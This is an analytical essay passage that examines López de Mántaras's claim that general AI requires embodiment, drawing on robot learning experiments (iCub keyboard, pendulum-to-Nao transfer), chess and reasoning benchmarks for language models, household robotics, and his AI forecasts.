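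Without the body model's corrections, many reaching errors were above 1 cm. The corrections brought almost all errors below 5 mm, the distance at which the robot's controller treated a movement as finished.

Even so, the corrections did not help the robot play on the original keyboard, where the keys were about 4 cm wide. A finger aimed at the middle of such a key can be off by almost 2 cm and still hit it. Ribes then doubled the number of keys, which put each note in two places and narrowed the keys to about 2 cm, so an error of just over 1 cm was enough to miss. On this keyboard, the body model clearly improved the success rate for the two hardest movements, from the second note to the third and from the third to the fourth.

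Ribes concludes that embodiment plays a key role in what the robot learns and how it acts. The reaching errors support this conclusion, since a robot with a different arm would have made different errors and had to learn a different model. But that model describes the robot's own arm, and a machine without an arm doesn't need it. The harder question for López de Mántaras is whether a machine needs a body to learn about the instrument.

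### How much the robot learned by itself

According to IIIA-CSIC, López de Mántaras's institute, the newspaper El País reported the result in June 2015 under a headline that means "The child robot learns by itself". That gives the robot too much credit, because people had to calibrate its workspace by guiding its hand to the corners of the keyboard and a series of other points. A person also chose the four notes it had to find. The robot kept the height and posture of its hand fixed, so it only had to learn positions on a flat surface.

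Ribes also decided how the robot should hear. Software reduced each short slice of sound to 20 numbers describing its tone, and a model he had already trained on random notes combined these into 38 numbers summarizing the whole note. Another program detected the start of each note and measured the time to the next one.

In 2020 López de Mántaras objected that people are often led to believe neural networks learn by themselves, although programmers put enormous effort into preparing them. His robot also took enormous effort by programmers to prepare.

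Ribes and his supervisors later relaxed one of these conditions. In *Where is my keyboard?*, Ribes, Cerquides and colleagues (2015) enabled a humanoid to recover after the object it was using had moved. The robot adapted what it had already learned instead of starting again.

López de Mántaras describes the finger positions as causes and the notes as effects. This is fair in one respect, because the robot chose where to put its finger and then heard what happened, so each touch was a small experiment. But the joint model, p(X,S), records only that certain positions and sounds occur together, as a table of sunrises and rooster crows would. The causal direction comes from the robot's design, which let it make a sound only by moving its finger. If someone had played the same note on a guitar, the robot could not have inferred from the model that the sound would not move its finger. The iCub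 learned what its actions do, but this falls well short of the explicit causal reasoning that López de Mántaras wants from general AI.

This way of exploring did not require a body either. Ribes ran some of the keyboard experiments on a simulated iCub, and before that he had compared exploration strategies on a toy problem with no robot. A program had to locate certain colours in an image divided into a four-by-four grid of coloured regions, sampling one point at a time. Choosing points by how much they were expected to reduce entropy was generally faster than choosing them at random, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the settings he tried. Random choice, however, found more of the places where each colour occurred. Like the iCub, the program benefited from choosing what to sample next.

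Before Ribes brought in the iCub, he had a program learn the notes and rhythms of the same virtual keyboard without a robot. But he did not directly compare the robot with a learner that had no body. A fair comparison would give a program a recording of the iCub's touches and the sounds they made. The program would have the same pairs of X and S, so the same learning rule would give it the same model of the instrument. It could not choose the touches and would depend on someone else having chosen them well. The experiment shows that a robot can learn an instrument by acting on it, but it gives no reason to think that a program could not learn it from such a recording.

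### Predicting motion from recordings

An earlier experiment in the thesis comes closer to such a comparison. Ribes mounted a camera on a wheeled robot and had the robot predict optical flow, which is how points in the image shift as the robot or the objects around it move. When the robot drives forward, for example, the floor near the bottom of the image moves quickly while distant walls hardly move.

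One Gaussian mixture learned to predict the coming flow from the current flow alone. A second mixture also knew which of five commands the robot was carrying out: stop, forward, backward, turn left or turn right. Ribes compared both with a naive rule that the flow will stay as it is, and measured the improvement as

e = 1 − (error of the model) / (error of the naive rule)

A value of 0 means no improvement, and 0.5 means that the model halved the error.

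The naive rule was hard to beat for predictions one or two time steps ahead, since little changes in so short a time. Beyond about 10 to 15 steps, the same view could lead to several quite different outcomes, and the command helped predict which one would follow. The model given the commands cut the error by almost half at nearly every size Ribes tried. Without the commands, only small models improved on the naive rule, and larger ones did worse, probably because they fitted accidental details of the training data.

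The robot could also use the model to anticipate collisions. Whenever its bumper hit something, a program assigned credit to the clusters that had been active just before, with more credit for the most recent ones. When these clusters became active again, the robot had a warning, usually more than a second before the impact. It failed to anticipate only one collision, which happened when it was already touching the obstacle, so driving forward hardly changed the view.

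This is good evidence that a system predicts better when it knows what actions are under way, but the system did not have to choose those actions. A person steered the robot with a joystick, and a separate computer learned by replaying the recorded images and commands. A robot had to produce the data, but the program that learned from it had, in effect, no body. V-JEPA 2 learned in the same way ten years later, from records of robot arms.

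### From a pendulum to a standing robot

López de Mántaras also values learning that carries over from one task to another. He usually contrasts this with AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind game-playing program, which had to learn chess and the related Japanese game shogi separately, from scratch. In 2020 he recalled a hopeful result from his own group, which had taught a robot to balance a double pendulum and then passed this knowledge to a second robot, which learned to walk significantly faster as a result.

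*Transferring knowledge as heuristics in reinforcement learning* (2015), which López de Mántaras wrote with Bianchi, Celiberto and others, describes a more modest experiment with a simulated pendulum and a simulated humanoid. The pendulum had two links and a motor only at the joint between them, and the program had to swing its tip up above the base. The humanoid, a model of the 57 cm tall Nao robot, learned to keep its balance, not to walk. It started each trial leaning forwards or backwards by up to 20 degrees and had to steady itself by moving its hips, knees and feet in half-degree steps.

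Both tasks used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns which ones bring the most reward. The program keeps a table Q(s,a), which estimates the long-term reward for taking action a in situation s. The transfer took three steps:

1. The program practised on the pendulum for 10,000 trials and stored 500 cases, each pairing a situation with an action that had worked well there.
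2. A neural network matched the actions of the two machines. Turning the pendulum's motor one way corresponded to moving the Nao's hips forward, and turning it the other way to moving them back.
3. While the Nao learned, the program looked up the stored case most like its current situation and gave the suggested action a bonus.

Most of the time, the Nao then took the action with the highest value of

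Q(s,a) + ξH(s,a)

where H is the bonus and ξ sets its weight. Occasionally it took a random action instead, so that it continued to explore. The bonus influences which action the program tries but does not enter the rule that updates Q from the rewards, so bad advice delays learning without preventing it. Bianchi and colleagues checked this on another task, driving a simulated car out of a valley. They deliberately gave the program the worst cases they could find. It did badly for the first 100 trials or so, but then learned to avoid the suggested actions and reached a good solution sooner than a program without any advice.

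The researchers ran 30 training sessions of 400 trials each. Until about trial 350, the Nao with pendulum experience did better than one learning from scratch. After that, the two performed equally well. The Nao with pendulum experience also did better than one given a simple hand-written rule to move the hips against the lean, but only for about the first 50 trials. The researchers had to find out by trial that the hips were the best joint for applying what was learned on the pendulum, and they left automating that choice to future work.

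The experiment supports what López de Mántaras says about transfer, since experience with one machine sped up learning on a very different one. It offers little support for the need for a physical body, because both machines were simulated and their bodies mattered only in that the simulators calculated how they would tip and swing. Bianchi, Santos and colleagues later used a related method on real robots, including small soccer-playing ones, in *Heuristically Accelerated Reinforcement Learning by Means of Case-Based Reasoning and Transfer Learning*. Other researchers have since gone well beyond balancing. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a two-legged robot whose neural network controlled its joints throughout a simplified one-on-one game.

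## What the claim implies for the arrival of general AI

If a machine needs a body to acquire general intelligence, making language models larger won't be enough. General AI could not arrive before robots that are able to learn it, and robotics usually advances more slowly than software. Robots cost money, wear out and need power. They have to combine information from sight, touch and the position of their own joints, and they gain experience only as fast as they can move.

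The iCub at the keyboard took a second or two for each touch. At two seconds per example, one robot would take about 23 days to collect a million examples and 63 years to collect a billion. A thousand robots could collect the billion in 23 days, so the delay depends partly on how much money is available for robots.

Even if general AI needs a body, that doesn't by itself determine when it will arrive. If today's robots are already good enough, the requirement causes no delay. If a simulated body is enough, hardware matters much less. And if engineers can copy what one robot has learned to others, only one robot has to learn it. López de Mántaras bases his own forecasts less on the state of robotics than on the difficulty of giving machines common sense and an understanding of meaning.

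### His forecasts since 2017

In *Artificial intelligence is not around the corner*, a BBVA interview dated 21 August 2017, López de Mántaras rejected the idea that machines would be smarter than people within 30 years. He thought a machine could already hold something like an intelligent conversation about a narrow subject such as banking. Open-ended conversation with a deep exchange of meaning was "not impossible", he said, but would take decades. Around 2018 he wrote that predictions of superintelligence within 25 years had little scientific merit.

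In his 2020 essay, López de Mántaras argued that AI's whole approach kept it far from general intelligence, and that more computing power would not fix this. He called robust conversation on a wide range of subjects a very distant goal, and doubted that analysing huge amounts of data would be enough to reach it. He gave no date for an embodied general AI and was not sure it was possible, but he ranked that question with the origin of life and urged researchers not to give up on it.

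By 2026 he sounded less keen on general AI as a goal. On 12 June, López de Mántaras, president of the scientific committee at CiTIUS, a research centre in Santiago de Compostela, received an award from Galicia's computer engineers. He gave ComputerWorld an interview about the occasion, which survives in an adaptation by the IT company Forgenex, *Generative AI is an energy and cognitive dead end* (2026). He recalled that people in the 1960s expected human-level AI within 15 or 20 years, and added, "We are in 2026 and that is not reality." He now wants researchers to combine generative AI with classical AI to solve specific problems instead of pursuing general AI.

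The failed forecasts of the 1960s are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but those forecasters knew nothing about today's systems. López de Mántaras's own forecast about conversation was too pessimistic. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, five years after the BBVA interview, and people now talk to chatbots about almost anything. He can still say that the exchange of meaning isn't deep. His 2020 claim is harder to defend, because the systems that made wide-ranging conversation possible learned mainly by analysing huge amounts of text.

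### Juan and the cash machine

The 2020 essay includes a short story about a man called Juan, who has no cash one Friday. After dinner he goes to the only cash machine in his village, but it is out of order and swallows his card. Walking home, he meets a friend. They have more than one beer at the village bar, and Juan comes home tipsy.

Readers can infer several things that the story doesn't state. Juan got no money from the machine, and he won't get his card back before Monday. Either his friend paid for the beer, or the bar's owners, who would know him in such a small place, let him pay later. López de Mántaras wrote that no existing system could make such inferences, which require an enormous amount of common-sense knowledge.

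Current language models make these inferences easily. They may have seen the answers to this particular story, since López de Mántaras published them with it, but they can also handle similar new stories. He was describing the systems of 2020 and did not say that no machine would ever make such inferences. Still, the models learned what they needed mostly from text, without living in a village or drinking a beer, so stories evidently convey enough of this knowledge even when they don't state it.

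Language models have more trouble working out what would happen if some fact about the world were different. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended questions of this kind. All fell well short of a perfect score, especially outside science and technology, where causes are less regular. These results support López de Mántaras's doubts about causal reasoning better than Juan's story now does.

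### Chess with the pieces swapped

In his 2024 slides, López de Mántaras uses a chess test to decide whether language models reason or recite. The model has to classify the opening moves of a game as legal or illegal, first in normal chess and then in a variant where knights and bishops have swapped starting squares. For example, a bishop on f1 can move to e2 once the pawn there has moved, but a knight on f1 cannot. Someone who understands the rules should do well on both. GPT-4 was right 90% of the time on normal chess and 54% on the variant, where guessing would give 50%.

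These figures are rounded from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which tested GPT-4 on 400 openings and measured 87.8% and 53.6%. GPT-4 correctly answered every control question about where the knights and bishops now stood, so it had not simply missed the instruction about the swap.

The slides also say that the models neither reason nor understand, which goes further than the study's findings. Chess was one of 11 tasks, and the models did better than chance on most of them even under the changed rules. When GPT-4 added two-digit numbers, its accuracy fell from 98.2% in base 10 to 38.6% in base 9. After 16 worked examples, its base 9 accuracy reached 88.4%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have some general skill but often rely on narrow procedures that work only under familiar conditions.

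Newer models still have this weakness. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in three sets of 500 positions. The first set came from well-known openings, the second from random but legal play, and the third from placing the pieces on the board at random. The rules are the same in all three, so a player who knows them should not break them more often in a strange position.

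At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal chess moves in 0.2% of the well-known positions and 51.6% of the scattered ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2% and 72.0%, though some of its errors were answers in an invalid format. GPT-5 proposed illegal moves in at least 70% of the scattered positions when it reasoned very little, but much less often with moderate reasoning. Even then, its moves in those positions were poor, each on average about as damaging as losing a knight or bishop.

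Models also did worse than good players at finding strong moves. For *Chess Puzzles* (2025), the research group Epoch AI generated 100 new positions, each with a single best move. In December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of them. Five experienced players each tried 20 of the puzzles, a sample slightly harder than the full set, and solved between 40% and 75%.

López de Mántaras is therefore right that a model can seem to have learned the rules of chess and then break them in an unfamiliar position. But it is hard to see how having a body would help. GPT-5 improved without one, by reasoning for longer. Pleiss and colleagues also tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. It has no body either, yet it made no illegal moves and played far better than the language models. Its programmers had built in the rules, so the comparison favours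 another of López de Mántaras's proposals, to combine neural networks with explicit rules.

### Loading the dishwasher

López de Mántaras's example of a robot loading a dishwasher has held up much better. He pointed out in 2020 that a kitchen contains too many objects and situations to list in advance. Phones, napkins and newspapers lie among the plates, and some dirty dishes are out of sight at the bottom of the sink. The robot would also have to judge by sight how fragile each thing is, which nobody knew how to make a machine do.

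Household robots are still at an early stage. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 3 December 2026) described folding a single towel as one of the trickiest tasks robots have faced, and one they are only now working out. *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (CBS News, August 2026) reported that startups were beginning to test humanoid robots in homes, but that experts expected wider adoption to take years.

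Some of these robots still need people to control them. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes a humanoid from the company Tau in the reporter's apartment, operated by people who watched through its cameras from Tau's headquarters a few miles away. Tau keeps the price of cleaning low because it wants the data. Developers of language models could start with the internet and digitised books, but no such collection exists for how hard to press on a mop or how to grip a cup.

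Data collection is slow, which supports López de Mántaras's view that physical skill will take time. He also expected a learning robot to break so many dishes that it would have to practise in a simulated kitchen. Tau avoids this problem by having a human operator, who already has common sense, decide what the robot does. The robot can then collect data in a real kitchen without breaking thousands of plates, and a program can learn from the recordings, as V-JEPA 2 did.

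López de Mántaras ends his 2024 slides with the wish that AI would do his laundry and dishes so that he could write and make art, instead of the other way round. AI is so far much better at writing than at washing up. In 2020 he noted that what people find easiest is often hardest for machines. How soon AI can do housework therefore depends on progress in robotics, but a machine evidently doesn't have to master housework before it can do advanced intellectual work.

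### Whether all AI is still specific

By late 2026, AI models without bodies had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. They also often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In his 2024 slides, López de Mántaras had classed theorem proving, board games and protein folding as specific AI. One of his examples was the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that a program solved in 1996. The label suited that program, which could do little except search for proofs of a certain kind.

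In his 2023 article for Barcelona City Council, López de Mántaras wrote that each AI system can carry out a single task effectively. That is true of Leela, which only plays chess, but not of a language model that can prove a theorem, repair a program and translate a letter. Such a model plays worse chess than Leela, but it can also explain the rules in Catalan and write a simple chess program.

Today's models are still not fully general, because they cannot do everything a person can and their skills may fail in unfamiliar situations. Their abilities are broad but uneven, and López de Mántaras's division of AI into specific and general does not cover such systems.

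When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, López de Mántaras rejected any suggestion that general AI had arrived. In *Reacción a "OpenAI’s new Astra model"*, a statement from September 2026, he called such talk a marketing strategy to attract investors. He said that Astra works only on the form of language and has no real connection to meaning. He also noted that its results were uneven, with worse scores than its predecessor on some benchmarks.

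In the same statement he says that some of Astra's most spectacular results require tools, memory and other components beyond a language model. He concludes that Astra is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines neural networks with symbolic methods. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with his claim that Astra works only on linguistic form. He has long recommended neurosymbolic AI, so if Astra is an example, its successes support that recommendation and show how far such a system can get without a body.

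### What could count against him

López de Mántaras's best reply is that this is competence without comprehension. A model may prove theorems and explain how Juan paid for his beer without understanding either. This reply fits his view that a general AI need not have a mind, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret, because he has used failures on such tasks to argue that machines do not understand.

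In 2020 López de Mántaras wrote that if translation systems understood language, they should be able to infer many things that a text leaves unsaid. He treated their failure to do so as evidence that they did not understand. By the same reasoning, a system's success at such inferences must be at least weak evidence that it does understand.

How much a pass raises the probability that a system understands depends on how easily it could pass without understanding. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system understands, and that it would pass 95% of the time if it does. If a system without understanding would pass only 30% of the time, a pass raises the probability of understanding to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. But if a system without understanding would pass 90% of the time, because it has read many similar stories, a pass raises the probability only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or 51%. López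 de Mántaras can therefore give Juan's story little weight, provided he gives equally little weight to other tests that a model could pass by imitation.

A better test would use situations the model could not have encountered in training. Researchers could have a person with a camera follow a model's instructions exactly in an unfamiliar kitchen and do nothing else. The person would do the physical work, but the model would have to predict what might spill, break or burn. If models trained without robot data or simulated bodies did as well as people on many such tests, physical and otherwise, that would be strong evidence that general ability doesn't require a body. If they kept failing tests passed by otherwise similar systems that had learned through a body, that would support López de Mántaras.

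López de Mántaras could answer that no behaviour proves understanding. Then no test result could count against his claim, but the claim would also give no reason to expect machines to fail at anything.

### How the forecast depends on "general"

López de Mántaras notes in his Astra statement that general AI has many definitions. If it means AI that can do most cognitive work, the need for a body gives little reason to expect a long delay. Models already do much of this work, and their main weakness is unreliability in unfamiliar situations. Longer reasoning has reduced that weakness in chess. Another few decades would be a surprisingly long wait for AI of this kind.

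OpenAI's broader definition, as López de Mántaras reports it, requires highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. Cooking, nursing and building are economically valuable too. If such physical work counts, robots have to improve a great deal before general AI arrives, and slow data collection becomes a serious constraint. His emphasis on the body is most useful for forecasting general AI under this definition, even if software could learn much of what it needs from other robots' recordings.

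If general AI means humanlike understanding, theorems and better robots are not enough to predict when it will arrive, and López de Mántaras does not offer a date. He could consistently say that it had not arrived even if machines had been doing most office work for years.
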